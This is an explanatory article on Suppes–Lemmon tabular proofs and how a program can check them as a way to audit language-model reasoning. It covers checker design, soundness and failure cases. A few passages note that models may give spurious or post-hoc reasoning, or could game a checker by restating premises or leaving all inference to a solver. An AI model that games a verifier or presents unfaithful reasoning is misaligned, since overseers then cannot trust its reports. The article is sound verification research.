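# Tabular proofs with per-line assumption sets as a format for checking language-model reasoning

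## What is a tabular proof, and why ask a language model to write one?

A tabular proof is a logical argument written as a numbered list of lines. Each line contains a statement, the rule and earlier lines that justify it, and the assumptions it still depends on. The layout is usually called Suppes–Lemmon, after the philosophers Patrick Suppes and E. J. Lemmon, whose textbooks of 1957 and 1965 taught it. It belongs to natural deduction, a family of proof systems with rules for introducing and using each logical connective ("and", "or", "not", "if ... then") and for reasoning from temporary assumptions.

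Language models now write out their reasoning step by step, before an answer or along with it. People want to know whether this text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is any good. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, object that most tests of logical reasoning score only the final answer, although models sometimes reach right answers through spurious inferences. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for judging single steps, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step unfaithful to the supplied text still ended in the correct answer.

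The obvious remedy is to read the trace, but this is hard when the trace is ordinary prose. A sentence that begins with "so" may draw on the sentence before it, one twenty lines up, the question, or a fact the model never wrote down. A supposition may also stay in force long after the writer should have dropped it. Before judging any step, the reader has to work out what it draws on and which suppositions are still in force. A tabular proof requires the writer to state both for every line.

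### Premises, validity and temporary assumptions

An argument is valid when its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true, and logicians then say that the premises entail the conclusion. Validity differs from truth, as Lemmon (1965) shows with two examples in *Beginning Logic*, where he calls valid arguments "sound". The first argument has the premises that Napoleon was German and that all Germans are Europeans, and concludes that Napoleon was European. The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but its first premise is false. The second has the true premises that Napoleon was French and that all French people are Europeans, and concludes that Hitler was Austrian. The conclusion is also true, but it has nothing to do with the premises. A grader who checks only the conclusion would pass both arguments.

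People also reason from statements they don't believe, or don't believe yet. To show that if Napoleon was German then he was European, we suppose that he was German, note that all Germans are Europeans, and conclude that he was European. That conclusion depends on the supposition, but the conditional "if he was German, he was European" doesn't, because it holds whatever Napoleon's nationality. Ending the dependence on a temporary assumption in this way is called discharge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021), most writers on the subject think this use of temporary assumptions distinguishes natural deduction from other methods of proof.

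Lemmon also distinguishes assumptions from premises, and a tabular proof records the two separately. An assumption is a statement that no step of the argument has produced. A premise is any statement that a particular step uses, whether an assumption or the result of an earlier step.

### The four columns and the running example

From left to right, a line consists of:

- the assumption set, which is the line numbers of all the undischarged assumptions on which the line rests;
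- the line's own number;
- a formula;
- the justification, which is the name of a rule and the numbers of the cited lines, the earlier lines from which the step is directly drawn.

Here is a complete proof that derives "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q". It serves as the running example from here on. The arrow means "if ... then", ¬ means "not", and ∧ means "and".

| Assumption set | Line | Formula | Justification |
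|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | p → q | A (given) |
| 2 | (2) | ¬q | A (given) |
| 3 | (3) | p | A (temporary) |
| 1, 3 | (4) | q | MPP: 1, 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (5) | q ∧ ¬q | ∧I: 2, 4 |
| 1, 2 | (6) | ¬p | RAA: 3, 5 |

Read aloud, it goes like this:

1. Assume that if p then q. The letter A marks an assumption. The word in brackets after it is only a note for the reader, and later tables leave it out. An assumption rests on itself, so its own number stands on the left.
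2. Assume not-q. This rests on line 2.
3. Assume p, for the time being. Nobody has to believe it, and the plan is to get rid of it.
4. Lines 1 and 3 give q. The rule is MPP, short for *modus ponendo ponens*: from a conditional and its "if" part, infer its "then" part. Line 4 rests on everything that its two cited lines rest on, which is 1 and 3.
5. Lines 2 and 4 together give "q and not-q", a contradiction. The rule, ∧I, joins two statements with "and". Line 2 rests on itself and line 4 on 1 and 3, so line 5 rests on all three assumptions.
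6. Since p has led to a contradiction, conclude not-p. This is *reductio ad absurdum*, RAA. It discharges assumption 3, and the conclusion rests on 1 and 2 only.

Here is the argument in everyday sentences. If the shop has sent the parcel, the tracking page shows it. The tracking page doesn't show it. Suppose the shop has sent the parcel anyway. Then the tracking page shows it, which contradicts the second statement. So, given the first two statements, the shop hasn't sent the parcel.

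The two sets of numbers confuse newcomers. Line 6 cites lines 3 and 5 but rests on lines 1 and 2. The cited lines are those from which the step is derived, while the assumption set contains what a person must accept to be bound by the result. Someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 is committed to not-p, even if they have never considered p.

Any line can also stand alone as a sequent, a statement that a formula follows from a listed set of formulas. Replace the numbers on the left with the formulas they refer to, and the last line becomes

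p → q, ¬q ⊢ ¬p

where Lemmon suggests reading the sign ⊢ as "therefore". The same translation turns line 5 into the claim that p → q, ¬q and p together entail a contradiction. The claim is correct, even though the formula on line 5 can never be true. So a line in the middle of a proof doesn't assert its formula outright. It asserts that the formula follows from the assumptions on its left.

When a line has nothing listed on its left, its formula rests on no assumptions and is called a theorem. The running example would reach a theorem in two more lines. Discharging assumption 2 gives "if not-q then not-p", which rests on line 1 alone, and discharging assumption 1 then removes the last assumption.

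The rule for assumptions lets a writer assume anything at any point. Lemmon defends this on the grounds that a logician's job is to make sure that conclusions follow from the assumptions, not to investigate whether the assumptions are true. A language model can't hide an assumption that it enters on its own line, because the assumption's number appears on the left of every line that depends on it. But the layout doesn't show whether the assumption is true.

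Reductio also lets the writer choose which assumption to discharge. Lemmon describes the discharged assumption as the one "we are blaming for the contradiction". If the writer had blamed line 2 instead, the same five lines would have yielded "not not-q" from lines 1 and 3.

The layout doesn't fix the list of rules, either. Lemmon proves the running example's sequent in three lines, because he has a rule (*modus tollendo tollens*) that derives ¬p directly from p → q and ¬q. The six-line version is useful here because it shows a temporary assumption and its discharge. MIT CSAIL's *The system P-ND* (2014), a course handout modelled on Suppes's book, puts the assumption set at the right-hand end of the line. Its version of reductio accepts a formula and its negation on two separate lines, so the proof would take five lines. A request for a tabular proof therefore has to tell the model which rules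 it may use, and the program that checks the proof has to use the same list.

### Where the layout comes from

In 1926 the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz pointed out to his seminar that mathematicians construct proofs by making an assumption and seeing where it leads, not from logical axioms as the formal systems of the day did. According to Pelletier's *A History of Natural Deduction and Elementary Logic Textbooks*, Stanisław Jaśkowski took up the problem of formalizing this method in the seminar and published a system in 1934. Gerhard Gentzen, working in Germany without contact with the Polish group, published another in 1934–35 and gave natural deduction its name.

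Gentzen and Jaśkowski both needed a way to show on paper which assumptions a formula depends on. Gentzen wrote proofs as trees, with the assumptions at the leaves and the conclusion at the root, so the writer has to copy an assumption into each branch that needs it. Jaśkowski drew a box around everything that followed from a supposition. In 1952 the American logician Frederic Fitch kept only the left edge of the box, a vertical line beside the steps made under an assumption, and proofs in this style are now named after him.

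W. V. Quine used bracketed numbers to refer to earlier lines in *Mathematical Logic* (1940), though by Pelletier's account natural deduction entered his books only in 1950. Suppes (1957) put the numbers of the assumptions to the left of each line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as shorthand for a system Gentzen published in 1936, in which every line was a sequent with its assumptions written out in full. Its preferred term for the Suppes–Lemmon style is therefore "sequent natural deduction" rather than natural deduction proper. However, the encyclopedia's *Notes to Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* acknowledge that Suppes never claimed to have got the method from Gentzen, and that he chose it because it seemed close to ordinary informal reasoning. Lemmon (1965) credited the rules to Gentzen and their detailed formulation to Suppes.

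Fitch's style became the most common in teaching. Of the 33 textbooks that Pelletier compared, 19 mark the scope of assumptions graphically, as Fitch's style does, and 7 follow Suppes. The books came from Pelletier's own shelf, and he warns against treating them as a scientific sample. So language models' training data probably contains more Fitch proofs than Suppes–Lemmon ones, although nobody seems to have counted.

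In Fitch's style, an assumption governs an unbroken block of lines, and no line inside the block can be used after the block closes. In Suppes's style, an assumption governs every line that lists its number, wherever that line appears. The textbook *Logic Primer* gives an example of how blocks can make a proof longer. To get from "if P, then Q and R" to the pair "if P then Q" and "if P then R", a proof in blocks has to assume P, derive "Q and R", and close the block to obtain the first conditional. Then it has to assume P again and repeat the same inference for the second. That takes ten lines. With assumption sets, the proof takes eight, because the line "Q and R" stays available after the first discharge, still marked as resting on P.

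Nearly everyone in this history wanted a notation close to the way people argue, which makes natural deduction an attractive target for a system trained on human writing. But the notation may not be as close as they hoped. Pelletier notes that psychologists' findings on how untrained people reason are far from universally accepted, and Gentzen, for one, wanted to capture the reasoning in mathematical proofs, which are a rather special kind of prose.

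### Answers, steps and process

Suppose a model receives the two facts about the parcel, replies that the shop hasn't sent it, and attaches the six lines. There are three things to check.

The easiest thing to check is the final answer. If a reader already knows whether the shop sent the parcel, they can compare that with what the model concluded. But this reveals little about the steps, partly because many steps in a free-form trace don't affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in such traces connect, found that only 14.4% of erroneous steps led to a wrong final answer, while 79.6% had no connection to the final answer. Many of these belonged to lines of thought that the model had abandoned. In a tabular proof, a reader can find the steps the conclusion didn't need by following the citations back from the last line and noting which lines they never reach.

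The layout is most useful for checking the steps. Lemmon told students that he could not yet offer them a mechanical way of finding proofs, but that "once discovered, a machine could certify them as valid". A language model can now look for the proof, and a proof checker can certify it. The checker is a program that tests whether each line follows the stated rules, without searching for a proof itself. It certifies only that the rules were followed. If the tracking page runs a day behind, line 1 is false and the answer may be wrong, but all six lines still pass. They also pass if "the tracking page doesn't show it" really meant that the page failed to load. That would be a mistake of formalisation, the translation of sentences into formulas, which happens before the checker runs.

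The third thing is the process that produced the answer. The model may have guessed "no" from the look of the question and composed the proof afterwards. Faithfulness here means the degree to which written reasoning reflects that process, and the four columns give no evidence of it. Other papers use the word differently. In *GRACE*, for example, a faithful step is one that keeps to the supplied text, which is possible regardless of what happened inside the model.

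If a model can write a tabular proof, readers can challenge each line separately, a program can find the first bad step, and the left-hand column of the last line lists every assumption the conclusion depends on. It is less clear whether models can write one. No one seems to have published an experiment that asks models for the full layout with its assumption column. The closest is ProofGrid, a benchmark by Arkoudas and Batzoglou in which models write, check and repair proofs in a pared-down natural-deduction language. Its problems are purely symbolic, so if models succeeded on them, that would not show whether they can put an English argument into the table without changing its meaning, and with each unstated premise on its own line.

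## How does a program check a tabular proof?

A proof checker reads the table once, from the top down, and tests each line against the lines above it. It makes no use of what p and q stand for. The procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
for each line n, from the top down:
    if the rule is A:
        expected = {n}
    otherwise:
        reject unless every cited line has a number below n
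        reject unless the formulas fit the rule's pattern
        expected = the set the rule computes from the cited lines
    reject unless the written assumption set equals expected

at the end:
    reject unless the last line is the target formula
    reject unless every assumption it rests on is a given premise
```

The pattern test checks that the formulas have the shapes the rule requires. For MPP, it looks for a conditional and its "if" part on the cited lines, and its "then" part on the new line. If the rule discharges an assumption, that assumption's line must have the letter A as its justification. On line 6 of the running example, the checker finds that line 3 is an assumption, that line 5 is a contradiction, and that the new formula is the negation of line 3. It then removes 3 from line 5's assumption set and gets {1, 2}, which matches the numbers on the left of line 6.

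The programmer also has to choose some small conventions that textbooks aren't always consistent about. In one proof, Lemmon cites lines 3 and 2, in that order, to join the formula on line 3 to the formula on line 2, so the order seems to matter. In a later proof he cites two lines in one order and joins their formulas in the other, as does line 5 of the running example. A checker that took the order literally would reject both the later proof and the running example. *Logic Primer* lets the proof's writer cite the two lines in either order, or cite the same line twice, which is the safer convention for a program.

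### The assumption set for each rule

There are only two basic ways to compute a new assumption set, as Allen (1992) points out in online notes for logic students. One is to merge the sets of the cited lines, and the other is to merge them and drop an assumption. Rule A is the exception, because it starts a new set. In the table below, X, Y and Z stand for formulas of any length, S(i) is the assumption set of line i, ∪ merges two sets, − removes a number from a set, and ∨ means "or".

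| Rule | Cited lines | New line | New assumption set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (assumption) | none | any formula | {n} |
| MPP | i: X → Y; j: X | Y | S(i) ∪ S(j) |
| ∧I (joining with "and") | i: X; j: Y | X ∧ Y | S(i) ∪ S(j) |
| ∧E (splitting an "and") | i: X ∧ Y | X, or Y | S(i) |
| ∨I (weakening to "or") | i: X | X ∨ Y, or Y ∨ X | S(i) |
| CP (conditional proof) | a: X, an assumption; c: Y | X → Y | S(c) − {a} |
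| RAA (reductio) | a: X, an assumption; c: Y ∧ ¬Y | ¬X | S(c) − {a} |
| ∨E (reasoning by cases) | d: X ∨ Y; a: X, an assumption; c: Z; b: Y, an assumption; e: Z | Z | S(d) ∪ (S(c) − {a}) ∪ (S(e) − {b}) |

Halvorson's *Dependency and Scope* gives a function of about a dozen lines that computes each proof line's assumption set in a system of twenty-one rules. For most of the rules, the function merges the assumption sets of the cited lines.

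Reasoning by cases is the awkward rule to check. In Lemmon's example, it is either raining or fine. If it is raining, it isn't fit to go for a walk. If it is fine, it must be very hot, so again it isn't fit to go for a walk. Therefore, it isn't fit to go for a walk. The rule cites five lines: the "either ... or" statement, the assumption that opens each case, and the conclusion reached in each case. A checker must accept repeated line numbers, because Lemmon derives P from "P or P" by citing line 1 once and line 2 four times.

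The brackets in the last row ensure that each case discharges only its own opening assumption. Suppose a writer assumes "p or q" on line 1, p on line 2 and q on line 3, joins the last two into "p and q" on line 4, then uses line 4 as the conclusion of both cases. The rule removes 2 in the first case, which leaves 3, and removes 3 in the second, which leaves 2, so the result still rests on lines 1, 2 and 3. A program that merged the two cases before removing both numbers would leave only line 1, and would accept the invalid inference from "p or q" to "p and q".

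### Why an accepted line follows from its assumptions

For every line the checker accepts, the formulas whose line numbers are in its assumption set entail the line's own formula. This invariant connects the checker's approval to entailment, even though the checker only compares symbols and sets of numbers.

The proof is by induction on the line number. We suppose that every line before line n has the property and show that line n has it too. If line n is an assumption, its set is {n}, so it has the property because a formula entails itself. Each of the other rules needs a short argument, and we give two as examples.

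For MPP, line n has the formula Y and cites line i, which is X → Y, and line j, which is X. Take any case in which all the formulas listed by S(i) ∪ S(j) are true.

1. Everything in S(i) is true, so X → Y is true, because line i comes earlier and has the property.
2. Everything in S(j) is true, so X is true, for the same reason.
3. A conditional with a true "if" part is true only when its "then" part is true. So Y is true.

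For conditional proof, the program checks that line n has the formula X → Y and cites the assumption X on line a and the result Y on line c. It also checks that line n's assumption set is S(c) − {a}, which is line c's assumption set with a removed.

1. If X is false in this case, X → Y is true, because a conditional is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part false.
2. If X is true, then everything in S(c) is true, since a was the only number the rule removed. Line c has the property, so Y is true, and therefore X → Y is true.

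Reductio works similarly. If X were true in such a case, the contradiction on line c would also be true, which is impossible, so X is false.

The numbered layout makes this proof easy to write, because each line already lists the assumptions it depends on. Nested subproofs take more work. LibreTexts' *Soundness for Derivations Formal Details* describes a direct proof for them that needs an induction on lines inside an induction on the complexity of the derivation, and says that it works "but it's a mess".

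### Generalising to "all"

For the rules so far, the program reads the formulas on the cited lines and uses their assumption sets only to compute the new line's set. Universal generalization, the rule for concluding that something holds of everything, also requires the program to look up the formulas of the assumptions in those sets.

Whether a proof can go from "parcel a is insured" to "every parcel is insured" depends on how the writer reached the first line. If the first line is itself an assumption, the step is invalid, since parcel a may be the only insured one. The step is valid if the writer derived the first line from the assumptions that everything the shop sends is insured and that every parcel comes from the shop. Neither assumption mentions parcel a, so the same reasoning would work for any other parcel.

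The cited line contains the same formula in both situations, so the checker uses that line's assumption set to tell them apart. It looks up the formulas on the lines numbered in the set and rejects the step if any of them contains the name a. Other assumptions in the table don't affect the step. For example, Halvorson gives a proof that assumes F(a) on line 2 and generalises from G(a) on line 4. The step is correct because G(a) depends only on line 1, which doesn't contain a.

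The name must also not appear in the conclusion. For example, "every parcel weighs the same as parcel a" doesn't follow from "parcel a weighs the same as parcel a".

Reasoning from a "some" statement needs a similar precaution. The writer gives a temporary name to the thing assumed to exist, and that name must not appear in the conclusion or in any other assumption used to reach the conclusion. Otherwise, one could infer "parcel a is late" from "some parcel is late".

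### Tables that fail

Wrong citations are the simplest failure, and people make them too. The following proof, which circulates online with a mistake in it, is meant to show that if either of two contradictions is true, then any statement r is true.

| Assumption set | Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | (p ∧ ¬p) ∨ (q ∧ ¬q) | A |
| 2 | (2) | p ∧ ¬p | A |
| 2 | (3) | p | ∧E: 2 |
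| 2 | (4) | ¬p | ∧E: 2 |
| 2 | (5) | r | SI: 3, 4 |
| 6 | (6) | q ∧ ¬q | A |
| 6 | (7) | q | ∧E: 6 |
| 6 | (8) | ¬q | ∧E: 2 |
| 6 | (9) | r | SI: 7, 8 |
| 1 | (10) | r | ∨E: 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 |

SI reuses a result that the writer has proved elsewhere, in this case that a statement and its negation together entail anything. A checker must have that result stored before it can accept lines 5 and 9.

The mistake is on line 8, which cites line 2 for ¬q. Line 2 is "p and ¬p", so splitting it can give p or ¬p but not ¬q. The assumption set doesn't match the citation either, since a line drawn from line 2 should rest on assumption 2, not 6. A human reader sees at once that the writer meant line 6 and reads on, but a checker rejects the line. It accepts the whole table once the citation is changed to 6.

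The same table also shows why reasoning by cases has to include S(d), the assumptions behind the "either ... or" statement. At least one online summary of the rule leaves them out. That version removes assumption 2 from line 5's set and assumption 6 from line 9's, which leaves line 10 with no assumptions. The checker would then certify r as a theorem. Since r can be any statement, the checker's approval would no longer be evidence that a proof is valid.

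Circular support is harder to spot, because each step can look fine by itself:

| Assumption set | Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | p → q | A |
| 2 | (2) | q → p | A |
| 1, 2 | (3) | p | MPP: 2, 4 |
| 1, 2 | (4) | q | MPP: 1, 3 |

If the shop has sent the parcel, the tracking page shows it, and if the tracking page shows it, the shop has sent it. Both statements are true when the shop has sent nothing and the page is blank, so they don't entail p. Lines 3 and 4 still fit the MPP pattern, and their assumption sets are consistent with each other. Only the test that cited lines come earlier catches the problem, because line 3 cites line 4. As Halvorson notes, a table in which every citation points to a smaller number can't contain a circle. The induction above depends on the same test, since it assumes that the cited lines already have the property.

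The checker accepts another kind of circularity, in which a writer assumes p and presents p as the conclusion. Lemmon defends this one-line proof as "entirely sound (though extremely dull)", and the proof openly shows that the conclusion rests on itself. So if a model assumes what it was supposed to show, every line passes, and only comparing the conclusion's assumptions with the given premises reveals the problem.

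That comparison also catches an assumption that the writer never discharged. Suppose the task gives lines 1 and 2 of the running example as premises, and a model stops after line 4 and answers that the tracking page shows the parcel. All four lines follow the rules, but line 4 rests on lines 1 and 3, and line 3 was only a supposition. The Logic Notes' *Assumption*, an entry in an online logic course's glossary, explains that the conclusion then depends on the leftover assumption, so the proof doesn't establish what it was meant to. If the model wrote only 1 on the left of line 4, the checker would compute {1, 3} and reject the line.

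Some programs, such as the web tool *Online proof checker*, test whether each line follows the rules but leave the user to check whether the proof reached its goal. Anyone who connects such a tool to a language model has to add that check. It should compare formulas, not line numbers, because a model could otherwise write a more convenient statement on line 1 than the one in the question.

### Discharging an assumption that nobody used

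Textbooks disagree about whether a writer may discharge an assumption that the cited result doesn't depend on. For example, the premise "the shop has sent the parcel" entails "if it is raining, the shop has sent the parcel", even though the rain is irrelevant.

*Logic Primer* allows a short proof that assumes P, assumes Q, and concludes "if Q then P" from the line with P, discharging Q. Lemmon doesn't allow this because the line with P rests only on P, so there is no Q to remove from its assumption set. *Elementary Logic* (2012), another textbook, also requires the discharged assumption to have played a part in the derivation. A writer can meet this requirement by joining P and Q into "P and Q" and then deriving P from that line. The new P rests on both assumptions, so the writer can discharge Q.

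A program can enforce the ban on discharging unused assumptions with one extra test, which rejects a conditional-proof step unless the assumption a is in S(c), the assumption set of line c. The soundness proof for conditional proof never used that condition, so the checker is equally trustworthy without it. The ban also achieves little, because a proof can get around it with two otherwise unnecessary lines. But an unused assumption may be a sign that the model failed to keep track of its argument, so it seems best to accept the step and attach a warning.

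### Cost and feedback

Checking a tabular proof takes little computation. Under the rules above, a line cites at most five others, so a table of a thousand lines needs at most five thousand look-ups, plus the work of comparing formulas and merging short lists of numbers. The number of possible cases doesn't affect this work, whereas a brute-force test of an entailment goes through every combination of true and false, and there are more than a billion of these for thirty sentence letters.

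A table contains each line only once, however many later lines cite it. Halvorson points out that unfolding a table into one of Gentzen's trees can make the proof exponentially larger, so a checker should work on the table directly.

Teachers have used programs like this for years. The Daemon Proof Checker, part of Allen and Menzel's teaching site *The Logic Machine* (2006), checks students' proofs and can give hints. Its exercises also suit Lemmon's book. *Symbolic Logic Tools*, the companion site to Halvorson's textbook, accepts typed proofs and photographs of handwritten ones. When Halvorson ran sixteen photographed student proofs through the software, it rejected two before testing their logic because they cited the wrong number of lines for a rule.

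*Using the Proof Editor*, from The Logic Notes, describes an editor that uses Lemmon's format, including the assumption column. The student enters a formula, the lines it cites, the rule and the assumptions, and the program checks each part as it is entered. Its error messages are brief and usually link to an explanation of the rule. The program counts a goal as reached when a line has the right formula and rests only on permitted assumptions.

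*LogicProof* (Perháč, Khashcha and Novotný, 2026) describes a tool that checks proofs in three stages. It checks whether the formula is well formed, then whether it fits the rule, and then whether the restrictions on names hold in the open assumptions. Thirty-five master's students tried the tool and reported that they corrected errors more easily than on paper. These self-reports don't show whether the students' proofs got better.

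*LAP*, a set of command-line tools (Siegel and Zhou, 2026), may give the most suitable feedback for a language model. Its input is plain text, with a full sequent on every line instead of assumption numbers. When a proof fails, the program identifies the step and the rule, then prints the premise, the conclusion, and an explanation of which condition they violate. The user edits the file and runs the command again. A script could pass the same message back to a model.

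The program can reject a step even when the inference is valid. In one sample error, the proof correctly derives "q or p" from p but cites the rule for a premise on the left of the "or", when p is on the right. A count of rejected lines therefore mixes reasoning errors with labeling errors, and someone measuring how well a model reasons has to separate the two.

A checker can stop at the first bad line or continue. Some course software continues as if the line had passed, so one run reports every separate mistake. This makes a proof easier to repair, but later lines that rely on the bad one have not been shown to follow from their assumptions.

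The program can also be wrong. Halvorson tested a translator by converting Lemmon proofs into Fitch's style and back, then comparing the results with the originals. Two of the Fitch proofs were malformed, with a premise inside a temporary block. They still converted back into exact copies of the originals, because the program recomputed the assumption sets from the justifications. Halvorson found the first only by looking at the output, and then wrote a separate test for the conditions of the Fitch layout.

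## What does the list of assumptions add to the list of cited lines?

A program can compute every assumption set from the cited lines and the rules, as the checking procedure already does. So one could drop the left-hand column and ask the model only for formulas and justifications, which would leave it less to write and fewer chances to make a mistake.

This objection is right about the final verdict, since a program that computes the sets correctly will reach the same decision about the conclusion whatever the model wrote on the left. But the written column gives the program something to compare with the sets it computes. If a model gets a line's formula and citations right but leaves a supposition off the left, the mismatch shows where the model failed to track that supposition.

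The comparison could also catch missing citations, which occur in human-written derivations too. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, examined derivations that people had written for logic problems, citing the premises or earlier steps behind each step. A language model translated the steps into formulas, and the solver Z3 tested whether the cited formulas entailed each one. Of the 1,305 steps tested, 230 failed, but 191 of these followed from the problem's full list of premises. One step concluded that some German politician had belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. It cited the premise about Heinrich Schmidt's memberships but not the premise that he was a German politician. If the annotator had also listed the step's assumptions and included both premises, the mismatch would have revealed the missing citation. But someone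 who forgets a premise in one column may forget it in the other, and nobody seems to have measured how often a model makes matching errors in both.

The column also lets a reader check a line on its own, as a sequent. Someone who doubts line 150 of a long proof can test it without reading the other 149. This works whether the model or the program filled in the column.

### Why tracing the citations back is not enough

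A line's citations can lead back to assumptions that the line does not rest on. In the running example, line 6 cites lines 3 and 5, line 5 cites 2 and 4, and line 4 cites 1 and 3, so the citations lead back to assumptions 1, 2 and 3. But line 6 rests only on 1 and 2, because the reductio discharged 3.

If no rule in a proof format discharges assumptions, following the citations back from a line correctly identifies the assumptions it rests on. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system with no such rules. Each step has an identifier, a list of citations, a formula and a rule. A program follows the citations back from the final answer and collects everything the answer depends on, including its premises.

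A tempting fix for proofs with discharge is to collect the trail and then delete every assumption that some step along it discharged. This fails when the proof uses the same assumption again elsewhere:

| Assumption set | Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | p | A |
| | (2) | p → p | CP: 1, 1 |
| 1 | (3) | p ∧ (p → p) | ∧I: 1, 2 |

Line 2 discharges assumption 1 and rests on no assumptions. Line 3 still rests on assumption 1, because it also cites line 1 directly. The fix would delete assumption 1 from the trail because line 2 discharged it. It would then certify line 3 as a theorem, and p along with it, whatever p stands for. To avoid this, the program has to remove an assumption at the step that discharges it and carry the remaining assumptions forward line by line, which produces the assumption column.

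### How a contradiction can prove anything

Several training systems test a step by asking a solver whether the cited formulas entail it. Suppose someone extends such a system so that models can reason from temporary assumptions. The program has to exempt these from the test, since no earlier line entails them. The following argument then passes:

| Assumption set | Line | Formula | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
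| 1 | (1) | p → q | premise |
| 2 | (2) | ¬q | premise |
| 3 | (3) | p | supposition |
| 1, 3 | (4) | q | 1, 3 |
| 1, 3 | (5) | q ∨ r | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (6) | r | 2, 5 |

Let r be "the shop owes the customer a thousand pounds". As before, we suppose that the shop has sent the parcel and conclude that the tracking page shows it. So either the page shows it or the shop owes the customer a thousand pounds. But the page doesn't show it, so the shop owes the money.

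Lines 4, 5 and 6 each follow from the lines they cite. But r does not follow from the two premises alone, since both premises are true and r is false when p, q and r are all false. Without the left-hand column, r would appear to follow from them. The assumption set shows that r depends on line 3, which contradicts the premises. Contradictory assumptions entail every formula, so the sequent on line 6 is valid but gives no reason to believe r.

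A shorter version of the argument derives "q and not-q" and then r directly from it. Ansari and Liza's program would catch this version, because it separately tests whether the cited formulas can all be true together and doesn't pass a step if they can't. But this test would miss the longer version, because "not q" and "q or r" can both be true. It would also reject the correct reductio in the running example, which has to cite a contradiction.

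This is not a flaw in their experiment, because the premises of every problem they kept were consistent, and valid steps from consistent premises never reach a contradiction. Zhang and colleagues' proof that a verified argument establishes its answer also explicitly assumes that the premises are consistent, and that all citations lead back to them. The problem arises only when the format allows temporary assumptions.

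A format can avoid lists of assumptions by putting each supposition inside the formula. The model writes "if p then q" and "if p then not-q" rather than supposing p, and concludes "not p" from the two. Each step then follows from the formulas it cites. But while three suppositions are in force, every line needs three "if" clauses, whereas a line in a tabular proof needs only three numbers.

### Two repairs

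One repair is to have the program compute the assumption sets and remove an assumption only when a discharge rule permits it. The model then can't present line 6 above as its answer, because line 6 still depends on line 3, which isn't a given premise. Reductio can't remove line 3, since r isn't a contradiction. Conditional proof can, but it yields "if p then r", which does follow from lines 1 and 2 because they rule out p.

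The drawback is that every step has to fit a named rule. Zhang and colleagues measured how much stricter this is. After training, 70.17% of a 7-billion-parameter model's steps followed from their citations, but only 41.19% also passed the test for the named rule. Before training, the figures were 67.64% and 18.91%. The gap exaggerates how often the model misapplied or misnamed a rule, because a step could pass the rule test only if the earlier steps it cited had passed too, so one failure could make several later steps fail. The figures also don't cover discharge, which the system doesn't have.

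The other repair is to give a solver the whole sequent and ask whether the formulas in the assumption set entail the formula on the line. If the model writes 1, 2 beside r, the solver finds the case in which p, q and r are all false, and the line fails. If the model writes 1, 2, 3, the line passes, but the final check against the given premises rejects r as an answer. The model doesn't have to name any rules and can take large steps.

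A program needs the rule names to compute the assumption sets, because they show which steps discharge an assumption. If the model omits the rule names, the assumption column is no longer redundant, since it is the only record that the model has discharged an assumption.

However, the whole-sequent test ignores the citations. A model could write the answer directly after the premises, with the right assumption numbers beside it, and leave all the reasoning to the solver. The 191 steps with inadequate citations would also pass if their assumption sets listed all the premises. The solver may also fail to decide a step when formulas contain "all" or "some". When Zhang and colleagues rechecked 31,588 steps with other solvers, one returned "unknown" on 1,240.

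Combining the two repairs seems best. For an ordinary step, a solver would test whether the cited formulas entail the new one, and the program would merge the cited lines' assumption sets. The previous section's argument for MPP applies to any such step. The model would name a rule only for steps that discharge an assumption or generalise from a name, and the program would check those steps against the rule's pattern. This allows larger steps and still shows that r rests on line 3. No one appears to have tried this with a language model.

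Neither repair helps if the given premises contradict each other, because they then entail r without any supposition. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to use a solver, describes a way to detect this. If the solver shows that the premises rule out both a claim and its negation, the premises can't all be true, and a query with the premises alone confirms it. In one example with twelve facts and twelve rules, the trained model found the contradiction in three steps, while the untrained one spent ten turns rewriting faulty solver code. In a tabular proof, a contradiction that rests only on given premises also shows that they can't all be true, and its assumption set narrows down which ones conflict.

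### When an assumption turns out to be false

Suppose we learn that the tracking page runs a day behind, so line 1 of the running example is false. The number 1 appears on the left of lines 1, 4, 5 and 6, so these lines lose their support. Lines 2 and 3 are unaffected. A program can find the affected lines by searching the assumption column for 1.

If we withdraw line 3 instead, lines 3, 4 and 5 lose their support, but line 6 keeps its own, even though it cites lines 3 and 5. Someone who relied on the citations would wrongly reject line 6. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program for monitoring conversations with language models. The program traces a claim's recorded dependencies and accepts the claim only if all of them still stand. Applied unchanged to the running example, it would reject line 6 once we withdrew the supposition.

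A line that loses its support may still be true on other grounds. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open-weight models and found that they often fail to account for this. In the simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The experimenters then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score.

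All the models answered correctly at first. After the withdrawal, accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. A short piece of written reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. In some of the remaining errors, the model apparently treated the candidate that lost priority as eliminated and compared only the other two. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same by 8.6 percentage points on this task, but by only 3.2 points on average over four tasks. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may well do better.

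A single tabular proof wouldn't solve this problem. If the proof derives "choose B" from B's priority, its last line loses its support when the priority is withdrawn, and the table doesn't show that the scores lead to the same choice. A solution needs a record of every known way to reach a claim.

### Keeping several sets for one claim

AI researchers built such records long before language models. According to *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990), Jon Doyle described the first general truth maintenance system in a 1978 master's thesis at MIT. A truth maintenance system stores each inference that another program draws and tracks what that program is currently entitled to believe. Doyle's version marked every statement as believed or not believed and required the believed statements to be consistent, so the program could explore only one set of assumptions at a time.

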